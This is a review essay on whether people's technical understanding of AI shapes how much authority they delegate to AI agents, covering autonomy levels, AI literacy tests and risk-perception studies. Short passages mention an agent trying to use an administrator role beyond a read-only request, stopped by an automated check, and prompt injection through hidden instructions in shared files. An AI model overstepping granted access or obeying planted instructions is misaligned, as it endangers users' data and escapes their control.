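# How technical understanding shapes willingness to delegate real authority to AI agents

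## Authority, agents and the kinds of technical knowledge

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. People who use one have to decide how much it may do without asking them. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether that decision depends on how well a person understands the technology. Their findings are hard to compare because "understanding" can mean several kinds of knowledge, and a person may have one kind without the others. "Willingness" can also mean anything from asking an AI system a question to letting it act alone.

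Take a company whose shared drive holds ten years of files: duplicates, drafts, old invoices, and somewhere among them contracts that the law obliges it to keep. An employee asks an agent to clean it up. The employee can hand over more or less of the job:

- The agent reads through the drive and lists the folders it would delete. The employee does the deleting. This is advice.
- The agent proposes a deletion, waits for a yes, carries it out and moves on to the next. The employee approves every step.
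- The agent works through the drive by itself while the employee watches, with the right to interrupt.
- The agent finishes the job under full authority, and the employee reads about it afterwards, if at all.

Delegation means giving an agent a task to carry out, rather than asking it for advice. Authority is the power to take actions or make final decisions without a person's approval. An employee who approves each of an agent's deletions has therefore delegated a lot of work but almost no authority.

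*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the scale more finely, by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver delegates more than the name suggests, because the agent plans and works alone and comes back only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The observer can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

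Often the developer makes that decision for the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask before each action unless the user chose auto-approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a change from August 14 for individual and team plans. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, as Anthropic grants, but the 97% approval rate also suggests that many users had stopped reading them. The new default also complicates research. A session under auto-approval usually reflected someone's choice before August, but it may now show only that the user left the settings alone.

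### Use, trust, and what an agent can reach

Using AI, trusting it and giving it authority are different things to measure. An employee responsible for contracts may use an agent daily for summaries but never let it change a file. They may trust it to spot duplicates but still make the final decision, because they are accountable for the contracts. With a full backup, they may even let it act freely without trusting it much. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) therefore asked separate questions about execution, trust and leadership in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*.

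Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, distinguish acceptance, which is willingness to use AI, from delegation, which means ceding authority to it in a role such as doctor or teacher. They analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries, but not all their survey items measure delegation. "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" is about ceding authority, while the item on AI companions asks only whether people would "use" one for support in daily tasks. Respondents were keenest on the companion and on a chatbot for minor mental health troubles, both worded as "use", and least keen on the teacher and the doctor, both worded as "let". The difference in wording may explain some of that ranking. The "use" items are better described as measuring receptivity, which is willingness to use AI or have it do a task and need not include giving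 it authority.

How much the employee has put at risk also depends on whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. Archiving a folder and deleting it both tidy the drive, but only deleting it can cause a permanent loss. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. They want tighter control over irreversible actions.

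Irreversible actions look rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put them at 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions, as classified by an AI model. But that is a share of actions, and a job contains many. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, a job of 100 actions would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. They surely cluster in certain jobs, since an agent that emails customers does so all day. The true share of jobs with an irreversible action is therefore probably lower than 55%, though it could still be far above 0.8%.

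Access matters as much. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can hardly affect the world because its only tool is a calculator. On the shared drive, an agent with full authority is fairly safe if it can only read one folder, but an agent with an administrator's password can do great damage between two approvals. Agents also sometimes try to use more access than the job needs. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automated check stopped it.

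Even giving an agent permission to read files carries a risk. The software developer Simon Willison cites deleting the wrong files as a typical agent accident, but he worries more about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. An attacker could easily hide them in a shared drive full of documents from outside the company.

### From language model to agent

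A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training steers those predictions towards useful answers. By itself, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of that text as commands. For example, the model might write a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command and adds the listing to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command based on that listing. This loop continues until the model writes that the job is finished.

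A user who knows this can infer that the agent has no information about a file beyond what the loop has put into its input. An agent that has read only file names could therefore mistake a signed contract named "old_draft_2" for an old draft. The closing report is also generated text, so the drive itself is better evidence of what happened to the files. However, as Verí (2026) points out in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a person can answer conceptual questions about language models and still take an agent's completion report as proof that the checks ran, or give a tool more access than its task requires.

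### Five things called technical understanding

Researchers now often measure AI literacy as knowledge of how AI works, using a test with right and wrong answers. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) built a test of 20 multiple-choice questions for students. In one question, students choose the statement that best describes a large language model. The right answer is that it generates text by predicting the next word from the words before. The wrong answers are that it summarises web pages, translates into several languages at once or fills in templates.

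Tests like this have limits that matter for questions about delegation. GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below average and less precise for those with more ability, so it can identify someone who mistakes a chatbot for a search engine but is poor at distinguishing a keen user from an engineer. Its questions also go out of date. One, about training cutoffs, asks whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately, which was a fair question about a model without tools in 2024 but has a different answer for an agent that can search the web.

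Self-rated knowledge is how much people say they know about AI. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave teachers in Taiwan a self-rating and a test built on the same framework. For using AI, the self-rating asked teachers how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, with the statement "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." A test question in the same category asked which classroom task suits a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming. Among the 288 teachers who completed both, some rated themselves well above their test results, some well below, and others close to them.

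A correlation of 1 would mean that self-ratings and test scores rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. The teachers' correlations between parts of the two measures ranged from .07 to .24. Verí pooled three other studies, with 2,765 people, and got a correlation of .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156. Squaring .055 gives the share of the variation in test scores that self-ratings account for, about 0.3%. All these numbers are hard to reconcile with a strong link, but the exact pooled figure deserves little weight because all three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and the largest reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other.

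A noisy test does not seem to explain the weak correlation between self-ratings and test scores either. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), scores on a 51-question test correlated .04 with self-ratings among 514 adults, but .58 with questions from two older tests. (The new test borrowed some of its questions from those two, which will have raised the second correlation.) Self-ratings probably reflect confidence and interest, and people judge "skilled" by different standards. They also seem to predict behaviour poorly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-reports predicted neither how they handled the AI system nor how well they did on the task, though nobody had validated the questionnaire for their age group.

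Practice is experience using agents. Companies can count it directly from their logs. Anthropic, for example, counts sessions and treats people with fewer than 50 as newer users. Users can't exaggerate their experience in a log, but logs record exposure rather than learning, because someone can click through 500 sessions without finding out what the commands do.

Subject expertise is command of the task itself, whether or not the person understands AI. On the shared drive, the records manager who knows which contracts have to stay has it. A small study by Jin and colleagues, in which 83 students interpreted data displays with a chatbot's help, shows why subject expertise should be measured separately. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reading charts scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on the task. For AI literacy the figure was 0.22, which was barely statistically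 significant. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT had no reliable relation to the score. Anthropic has since used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to study a related question, whether someone without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

Professional AI research is the last of the five, and researchers usually identify it from a person's job or publications rather than a test. It may not correspond closely to literacy scores. In the sample of 514 adults, people with a computing background scored higher on the test than everyone else, but that background accounted for only 5% of the variation in scores. Computing is a much broader category than AI research. Even so, a specialist may know a great deal about training models but very little about supervising one that is working on a file server.

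Verí sketches three people to show why these measures can diverge. One knows a lot about AI but relies on it badly. Another has little technical knowledge but checks everything carefully. The third runs an agent safely through a familiar routine but could not explain how the model works. In a review of 24 publications, Verí found no validated test of the whole skill of supervising an agent, which includes limiting its scope, setting its permissions and recovering from its mistakes. Studies are therefore least able to measure the kind of knowledge most directly relevant to delegation.

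Scenario tests come closer. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes one in which US Navy and Marine personnel work out why an AI system has gone wrong and what to do about it. People who scored higher also tended to do better in a competition, but the test was originally one of that competition's tasks.

### Calibration, and giving too much or too little

Calibration is the match between how reliable people think an agent is and how reliable it is. An employee who believes the agent sorts 99 files in 100 correctly is badly calibrated if it really sorts 90. Over-delegation means giving an agent more authority than its reliability and the stakes justify, and under-delegation means giving it less. The right amount of authority also depends on how much harm an error would do and how much work checking takes, so even a well-calibrated employee can over-delegate. If the drive holds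 10,000 files and the employee correctly expects 1% errors, a hundred misfiled documents would be a nuisance, but a hundred wrongly deleted ones could include the contracts. An employee who knows the error rate but forgets about the contracts over-delegates, while one who overrates the agent but has kept a backup may do no harm.

### How knowledge could change the decision

A person who doesn't know how an agent works may find it almost magical and delegate the job to it partly for that reason. Learning that it predicts text would make it seem less magical and make the person somewhat less willing to delegate.

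Technical understanding could make agents seem either more or less risky. New and opaque hazards tend to frighten people, so understanding agents ought to calm them and lead them to delegate more. But it also teaches them about specific dangers, such as instructions hidden in a document, which give them reason to delegate less. Understanding also affects beliefs about what agents can do. It should lead people who overrate agents to delegate less and people who underrate them, for instance because they learned about language models before the models had tools, to delegate more.

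Practice with agents should mostly lead people to loosen control, as long as most sessions go well, though one lost folder would lead them to tighten it again. Practice may also move them from approving each step to watching and interrupting. Being able to check an agent's work, which comes largely from subject expertise, makes it less risky to give the agent authority. A records manager who can spot a wrong deletion in the log and restore the file has less to lose by letting the agent run. But the same manager will also notice more of the agent's mistakes and could perhaps do the job unaided in an afternoon, which are both reasons to delegate less.

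Technical knowledge can push the same person in both directions. A software engineer may be less willing to delegate to an agent because it inspires little wonder, but more willing because they are well able to check it. A survey could therefore find no overall relation between knowledge and delegation even if both effects are strong. Willingness to delegate can also lead people to learn about AI. People who like AI use it more, read more about it and may rate their own knowledge higher, so a survey taken at a single point in time cannot show whether knowledge increased their willingness or the other way round.

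## Whether people who know less about AI want it more

Most people expect those who understand AI best to want to use it most. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups to predict how knowledge of AI relates to wanting to use it: 63 users of X, 30 users of LinkedIn, 38 business students and 301 members of an online survey panel. In each group, 64% to 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and no more than 19% predicted the opposite. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who know more about AI.

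Most of the studies found instead that people who scored lower on a test of AI literacy tended to be more receptive to AI. The team had not been looking for this, according to Longoni's account in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025). Reviewers of a different paper had asked whether AI literacy affected its results, so the team wrote a test and, as a sanity check, looked at whether scores predicted AI adoption. Lower scores predicted more adoption, the opposite of what the team expected. The researchers assumed they had made a mistake and repeatedly reran the study, with the same result. They then preregistered six of the seven studies they published, recording their plans before collecting the data.

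### Seven studies and two tests

Study 1 compares countries. It measures AI literacy with an index of AI "talent" that combines job titles, programming activity and coursework. It measures receptivity with a late 2021 Ipsos poll that asked people whether they agreed with four statements, including one that AI products make their lives easier. Across the 27 countries with both measures, agreement fell by 8.80 percentage points for each unit of the logarithm of AI talent, so agreement would be about 6 points lower in a country with twice as much talent (8.80 × ln 2 ≈ 6.1). When the researchers controlled for human development, that difference shrank to less than 4 points. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the engineers who raise a country's index and the people who answer its polls are mostly different people.

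The other six studies tested individuals. The team wrote a 25-question test that covers, for example, what training data are for, where "the cloud" keeps people's data and which language can program a robot. For a 17-question version, they had Claude and ChatGPT each write a question for every item on a published list of 17 AI competencies, then kept the question that fitted each competency best. One question is which of four things does not run on AI, and the correct answer is a basic calculator.

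The table shows the change in receptivity associated with one more correct answer in five of these studies. The last column is the share of the variation in receptivity that test scores account for, calculated from the published t statistics as t² ÷ (t² + degrees of freedom).

| Study | People | Test | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
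| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Would use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 17 questions | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −.09 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults, with quotas to match the population | 25 questions | AI or a human for five tasks (1–7) | −.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 members of the Prolific panel | 17 questions | Agreement with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −.04 | 0.5% |
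| 6 | 1,099 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 25 questions | AI or a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −.05 | 4% |

Study 4 has the strongest link between knowing less about AI and wanting it more, and probably the best sample. People rated whether they would rather have a human or an AI algorithm do things like design a business plan or come up with a funny story, from 1 ("Definitely prefer the human") to 7 ("Definitely prefer the AI algorithm"). The coefficient was −.10 per correct answer, so someone who answered 16 questions correctly would be predicted to give a rating 0.5 points lower than someone who answered 11 correctly, a difference in scores of slightly more than one standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is 0.4 to 0.55 points.

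A half-point difference matters when comparing averages, but it is a weak guide to which of two people is keener on AI. The underlying correlation is about −.32. If two people were drawn at random from the sample, the one with the lower test score would be keener on AI roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In Study 5 the figure would be about 52%. Test scores therefore hardly predict people's general attitude to AI products, but they predict attitudes to particular tasks or tools somewhat better.

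### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to the awe people feel when AI does tasks that seem to need a human quality. For example, an AI system can predict how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows about pattern-matching can see how it might do this without finding anything funny, but someone who doesn't may conclude that it has a sense of humour. The system then seems magical, and that awe makes people want to use it. Knowing more about AI would make the system seem less magical, and so less appealing.

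In Study 4, people rated how far they agreed with seven statements about magic, such as that AI "seems like wizardry". People with lower test scores agreed more. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between knowing less about AI and wanting it more runs through seeing it as magic. That route was between −.01 and −.03 per correct answer, out of a total of −.10, so magic accounts for about 10% to 30% of the link. Study 5 added questions about awe. The route through magic and then awe was between −.02 and −.05, about as large as the whole link of −.04, though that link was tiny.

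People answered all these questions in one sitting, so the analysis can't show that wonder came first. Someone who already likes AI may well agree that it makes them feel "witness to something grand". A supplementary experiment with 1,032 people was a better test because it varied how magical AI seemed, to see whether the link between literacy and willingness changed too. Half read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI-generated music and half about its "practical and efficient" world. Everyone then said how likely they were to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. The correlation between literacy and willingness was −.12 in the magical version and −.06 in the practical one. The difference was in the direction the theory predicts but far from significant (p = .38).

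Awe of AI may also discourage people from using it. In *Perceived Mystique In Generative AI*, Seibel and Maier (2026) propose that crediting AI with some transcendent agency beyond its algorithms can lead people either to over-rely on it or to avoid it entirely. There is a hint of this in Study 5, where low scorers reported more awe than high scorers but also more fear that AI would harm humanity.

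High scorers were less eager than low scorers to have AI do many of the tasks in the surveys, but by several measures they thought better of it. In Study 5, five more correct answers went with rating AI's capability 0.35 points higher and fear of it 0.45 points lower, both on seven-point scales. The negative link between literacy and receptivity grew stronger when the researchers controlled for these two ratings. In follow-ups to Study 6, with about 200 people each, high scorers also thought it more ethical to have AI do the 26 tasks, although they did not think AI significantly more capable of doing them. In Study 3, they were more willing to adopt new technology in general. Futurism, a news site, quoted Tully as saying that the people who know the most about wine are wine lovers, but "With AI, it's the opposite," which seems too strong given these results.

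### The tasks for which the link reverses

Study 7 is the most relevant of the seven to AI agents because it varied the kind of task. The researchers had Claude write ten pairs of tasks, each pair from one field. One task in each pair was meant to need distinctly human qualities, and the other to need qualities that people and machines share, such as logic. The pairs included:

- writing an opinionated editorial, or checking facts and sources for a news outlet
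- giving end-of-life care and counselling, or analysing medical test results
- creating a fusion dish that represents a cultural heritage, or scaling up a recipe for 4–6 people to feed 75–100
- designing a memorable wedding for a hotel chain, or managing its room bookings

A separate group of 102 people confirmed that the two kinds of task seemed to need different qualities. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,006 people to rate either the ten human tasks or the ten others. For each task, people said whether they would prefer a human or an AI algorithm to make the key decision.

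Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test went with a rating 0.12 points lower for the human tasks and 0.08 points higher for the other tasks. Someone with five more correct answers would be 0.6 points less keen on having AI write the editorial and 0.4 points keener on having it check the facts. Both slopes and the difference between them were statistically clear. The kind of task mattered more than knowledge did. For a person with an average score, the rating was 1.17 points lower for the human tasks than for the others, about the same drop as went with ten extra correct answers on the human tasks.

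The reversal fits the magic explanation. Multiplying a recipe by fifteen doesn't inspire awe, so high scorers' better opinion of AI's abilities can make them more willing than low scorers to use it. But the paired tasks also differ in how easily someone can check the result. A scaled-up recipe is right or wrong, and a hotel can see whether it has double-booked a room, but people can disagree about whether the editorial is good. People who understand AI may instead prefer it for work that someone can check. Study 6 can't settle which explanation is right, because the negative link there was also weaker for tasks that people rated as more objective, which are usually easier to check.

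Most agent work today probably resembles the tasks for which the link reversed. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads, though download counts will lean towards programmers, who are the most likely to install such tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that people using OpenAI's agent Codex in organisations also concentrated on coding, while OpenAI's own staff did more research and business work. Nobody seems to have asked the public whether programming needs distinctly human qualities. Still, logic and computation were among the shared qualities in Study 7, and sorting files or matching invoices looks more like managing room bookings than like designing a wedding.

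If Study 7 carries over to agents, people who understand AI better should be slightly more willing to have an agent do that sort of work, but less willing when the job calls for tact or taste. An employee who knows a lot about AI might let an agent find duplicate files on a shared drive but prefer to write personally to a client about a deleted contract. People seem to sort agent tasks roughly this way. When Wheeler and colleagues asked US adults how they would want AI to do various tasks, respondents wanted it to carry out the task itself in 77% of answers about scheduling appointments, and wanted help or collaboration in 92% of answers about support with emotional distress.

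### Problems with the evidence

All seven studies are correlational. Study 7 assigned tasks at random, but no study assigned knowledge at random, and Longoni calls the work "purely descriptive". Experiments that teach people about AI could better show whether knowledge changes how much they want it. Learning through use is unlikely to explain the correlation, because it would make heavy users score higher on AI literacy, not lower. General knowledge is a more plausible explanation, because it correlated .51 with AI literacy in Study 3 and was also associated with less use of AI. But the link with AI literacy held when the researchers controlled for general knowledge.

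Study 3 is the only one that asked about use of real products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed its public data. The overall link between lower literacy and greater use held up under several statistical models, but it came mostly from four kinds of tool: image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. The predicted chance of never having used such a tool was 50% for people two standard deviations below the average literacy score and 82% for people two above it. For writing assistants like ChatGPT, the figures were 27% and 35%. The link for writing assistants was significant with the control variables that Tully and colleagues had used (p = .01) but not with another set (p = .39), so it can't be ruled out.

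The magic explanation doesn't easily account for this. Writing prose is surely a more human task than managing an inbox or monitoring sleep, so if wonder were the cause, the link should have been strongest for writing assistants. Perhaps ChatGPT had already become too familiar to seem magical. As Inouzhe Valdes points out, testing this would require new data on how magical each tool seems to people.

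Careless answering might explain some of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will get about 4 of the 17 questions right and average 3 on a five-point scale of past use. For each of the four less common kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% of the people in Study 3 had never used it, so a random clicker would look like a heavy user of all four by comparison. Answers about writing assistants were spread along the scale, so a random clicker would hardly stand out there.

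Something similar could happen in Study 7, where people who click at random would average 4 on the seven-point scale. If careful respondents prefer a human for end-of-life counselling and an algorithm for scaling up a recipe, those who click at random will seem more open to AI than the careful respondents for the counselling and less open to it for the recipe. That would produce a reversal even if nobody found AI magical.

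The researchers used attention checks, but several only asked for simple arithmetic such as 12 − 4. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed a harder check. The link in that study stayed significant without those students, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it. Anyone could test this further by dropping people with near-chance scores from the public data.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three. In an exploratory analysis, people who scored higher on an AI literacy test perceived the difference more strongly. This may be because knowledge helps people read an interface, or because people who pay attention to a test also pay attention to the screen.

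The test has its own faults. Neither version has a question about how a language model or an agent works. In the version that chatbots wrote, the correct term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can is "General AI", and "Strong AI" is counted as wrong, although people often use the two interchangeably. The correct answer for how AI systems are programmed is "by computer code", and "using data" is counted as wrong, although a language model gets most of its behaviour from data.

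Another question, about where AI typically excels, probably affects the results directly. The right answer is pattern recognition, not creativity, emotional understanding or moral reasoning. People who think AI is good at creative work lose a mark, and they are presumably also the people who would have it design a fashion collection, one of the human tasks in Study 7. The test therefore measures a little of the attitude it is meant to predict. This overlap can't be the main explanation for the link, though, because the link remained for both versions of the test when the researchers pooled the studies without Study 7 and used only the technical questions.

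A bigger limitation for decisions about agents is that the studies measured receptivity to AI and hardly measured willingness to give it authority. People can agree that AI products make life easier without delegating anything to them. Study 2 comes closest to measuring authority. Students chose among five options, which ranged from not using the chatbot, to taking ideas from it, to rewriting its draft, to handing in its essay as written. Low scorers were more likely to use the chatbot at all, but the published results don't show whether, among the students who would use it, low scorers would also check it less. Participants in Studies 6 and 7 were asked who should make the "key decision", but the decisions were hypothetical and they had nothing at stake. In a webinar for marketers, Tully and colleagues said that low literacy can lead to "uncritical adoption". That may be true, but they measured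 adoption and preferences and didn't test whether people would catch an AI's mistakes.

The systems have also changed since these studies. The Ipsos respondents answered a year before ChatGPT's release, and the students in Study 2 judged a page of ChatGPT-3's writing. According to Stein, tools that let agents act, for example by editing files or sending emails, grew from 27% of agent tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tully and colleagues accept that better systems could change the relationship. If high scorers hold back because AI's feats don't impress them, they might change their minds about a system that is plainly useful, and low scorers may find AI less magical once they use it every day.

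No independent team seems to have repeated Tully and colleagues' studies with new participants yet. This matters because a related finding failed to replicate. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* reports that Moore and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in its title in 2024 and found effects close to zero. Tully and colleagues have stronger evidence, from several large samples and two tests, but the same team ran every study.

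### Studies in which knowledge goes with more trust

Other surveys find the opposite relationship. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, those who trusted generative AI one standard deviation more rated their own AI literacy 0.69 standard deviations higher. This link is far stronger than any in the individual studies by Tully and colleagues. But the survey measured self-rated knowledge, which was only weakly related to test scores in the studies described earlier, so the Chinese and American results could both be right.

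Self-ratings don't explain every disagreement, though. *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, a survey from Singapore, reviews earlier research on knowledge and acceptance. Some of the studies that found a positive link measured how much people thought they knew, but two measured objective knowledge. One, a survey across several Arab countries, found that people who knew more about AI were more inclined to use medical AI. The other found that people who knew more about autonomous vehicles were more supportive of them.

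These two results count against any general rule that knowledge makes people want AI less. They fit more easily with Study 7, since driving and reading test results seem to be the kind of tasks for which the link in that study was positive. Knowing about self-driving cars is also different from knowing about AI in general, and may come from an existing interest in the cars.

Wheeler and colleagues come closest to asking about agents. They found that self-rated AI knowledge did not significantly predict how much of a task people wanted an AI system to do. However, their study was poorly suited to finding a relationship, because everyone in it had used AI before and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable, which left few less knowledgeable people for comparison. The statistical model also controlled for trust in the agent, which was strongly related to how much people wanted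 to hand over. If knowledge affects delegation by changing trust, the model's estimate of the effect of knowledge would leave that part out.

A single score may also combine kinds of knowledge that are linked to different attitudes toward AI. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who reported a better understanding of AI ethics found uses of AI less acceptable, while general skill with AI made almost no difference to judgements about personal uses. Tully and colleagues looked for a similar split by separating questions about limitations and ethics from technical ones, but higher scores on both groups predicted lower receptivity. However, their ethics group is an odd mixture that includes questions about bias in algorithms, where to keep passwords, and the security standard for payment cards.

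## How knowledge changes the sense of risk

In the surveys by Tully and colleagues, people who scored higher on an AI literacy test feared AI less but were also less eager to use it. So fear of AI can't be the main thing that holds knowledgeable people back, though it may still affect how much authority they give an agent. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes a hazard frightening, mostly for dangers such as nuclear power and handguns. They have only recently applied their method to AI.

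### How psychologists map hazards

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, including some members' husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Their method, the psychometric method, has four steps:

1. Each person rates every hazard on nine seven-point scales. They say how voluntary the risk is, how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed to it know the risk, how well science knows it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.
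2. The researchers average the ratings across people, which gives nine averages for each of the 30 hazards.
3. They correlate every pair of scales across the hazards.
4. They use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for those correlations.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 US adults recruited online in 2013. The fourth step works because the nine scales overlap so much. In the 2013 data, newer hazards tended to seem less well known to the people exposed to them (a correlation of .86), and hazards that people could control tended to inspire less dread (−.70). Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the average ratings in 1978 and 84% in 2013.

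Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) gave the two factors the names most researchers now use. Dread risk is how catastrophic, uncontrollable and frightening a hazard feels. Unknown risk is how new, unobservable and poorly understood it seems. Researchers can score each hazard on both factors and plot it on a map with dread risk on one axis and unknown risk on the other.

Nuclear power is the best-known point on that map. According to *Rating the Risks*, people in the 1970s put it at or near the bad end of every scale, and the League members judged it the riskiest of the 30 hazards. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar and much less dreadful. By 2013, nuclear power had become fairly familiar and ranked only tenth on unknown risk, but it still averaged 5.28 out of 7 on the dread scale, and people rated it the second-riskiest hazard, after handguns. The two samples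 were different, so the comparison over time isn't clean, but it suggests that people can still see a technology as dangerous after it becomes familiar.

Dread matters more than unfamiliarity in most of this research. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* reports that the more lay people dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want it regulated. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, after allowing for dread, people judged hazards with higher unknown risk to be slightly less risky. This is probably because the familiar hazards on the list include handguns and smoking, which are well known because they kill so many people.

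These results compare hazards using averages, so they can't show whether people who know more about a hazard fear it less than people who know little about it. That requires data on how individuals differ.

### Why people who see more benefit see less risk

A person deciding whether to take a risk also considers what they stand to gain. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a simple model of this:

willingness = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

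Here *b* is how much the person minds risk. Suppose an employee rates the benefit of having an agent clean up a shared drive at 6 and the risk at 4, and has a *b* of 0.5. Their willingness is 6 − (0.5 × 4) = 4. If a good demonstration raises the perceived benefit to 7, willingness should rise to 5.

The employee's willingness may rise further, because people don't seem to judge risk and benefit separately. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that people who judge a technology to be high in benefit tend to judge it low in risk, and that both judgements are linked to how they feel about it overall. If the demonstration also makes the employee like the agent, and they lower their risk rating from 4 to 3, their willingness rises to 5.5, even though they have learned nothing about the risk.

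In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this explanation with 54 psychology students, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars and pesticides. They reasoned that students in a hurry would rely more on their feelings, which should strengthen the link between risk and benefit. The average student's two sets of ratings correlated −.33 with no time limit and −.45 with about five seconds per item. That difference was only borderline significant, but a second experiment also supported the explanation. Information that made people like or dislike a technology changed how they judged both its risk and its benefit.

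Fischhoff and colleagues, however, found little relation between perceived risk and benefit across 30 hazards, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none. Both teams had one group rate the risks and another rate the benefits, so no one's feelings could influence both ratings. They also told the first group to judge the risk of dying and the second to count benefits such as jobs and money, which may have encouraged both groups to think more carefully.

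If a course on AI agents lowers people's sense of risk, it is hard to tell what they learned, because people also tend to see less risk in things they like. They may have learned which precautions work, or they may just have come to like agents.

Schwesig, Brich and colleagues found in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* that people's perceptions of AI's risks and opportunities predict whether they are willing to use it. This is evidence about willingness to use AI, not willingness to give it authority.

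### Where generative AI falls on the map

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) applied the psychometric method to seven digital hazards: sharing information on social media, malware, browsing the internet, phishing, identity theft, the theft of login details, and generative AI. The study surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, 156 in IT and 144 in other sectors. Each person rated how risky each hazard was from 1 to 7, then rated it on nine scales much like the original ones.

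People found generative AI unfamiliar but not especially dangerous. Of the seven items they rated, it had the highest average for unknown risk, at 4.50, followed by sharing information on social media, at 3.56. But it was in the middle for dread, and they rated its overall risk at 3.94, lower than everything except browsing the internet.

Unlike the older studies, this one also shows how individuals differ. People who dreaded AI more thought it riskier, with a correlation of .47. Given how widely the ratings varied, someone one point higher on dread would be expected to rate AI about 0.8 points riskier. The correlation between unknown risk and overall risk was −.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −.16 to .06. Even at the top of that range, someone who found AI one point less unknown would rate it only about 0.12 points less risky. If knowledge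 lowers perceived risk only by making AI familiar, the effect is probably small.

The researchers then sorted the workers into four profiles by their ratings of all seven hazards. The table gives the averages for each profile. A negative optimism score means that people thought they were less at risk than others like them.

| Profile | People | Work in IT | Self-rated security expertise (1–7) | Dread of AI (1–7) | Unknown risk of AI (1–7) | Optimism (−2 to 2) |
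|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant Realists | 37 | 78% | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.07 | −1.11 |
| Under-concerned Optimists | 97 | 57% | 4.60 | 4.12 | 4.42 | −1.00 |
| Anxious & Uncertain | 76 | 46% | 4.12 | 4.95 | 4.79 | −0.75 |
| Concerned Bystanders | 90 | 41% | 3.81 | 4.10 | 4.52 | −0.67 |

People in all four profiles found AI the least familiar of the seven hazards. Even the Vigilant Realists, who rated their own expertise highest, gave AI 4.07 for unknown risk and no other hazard more than 2.93. Knowing about phishing and malware doesn't seem to make people feel that they understand AI.

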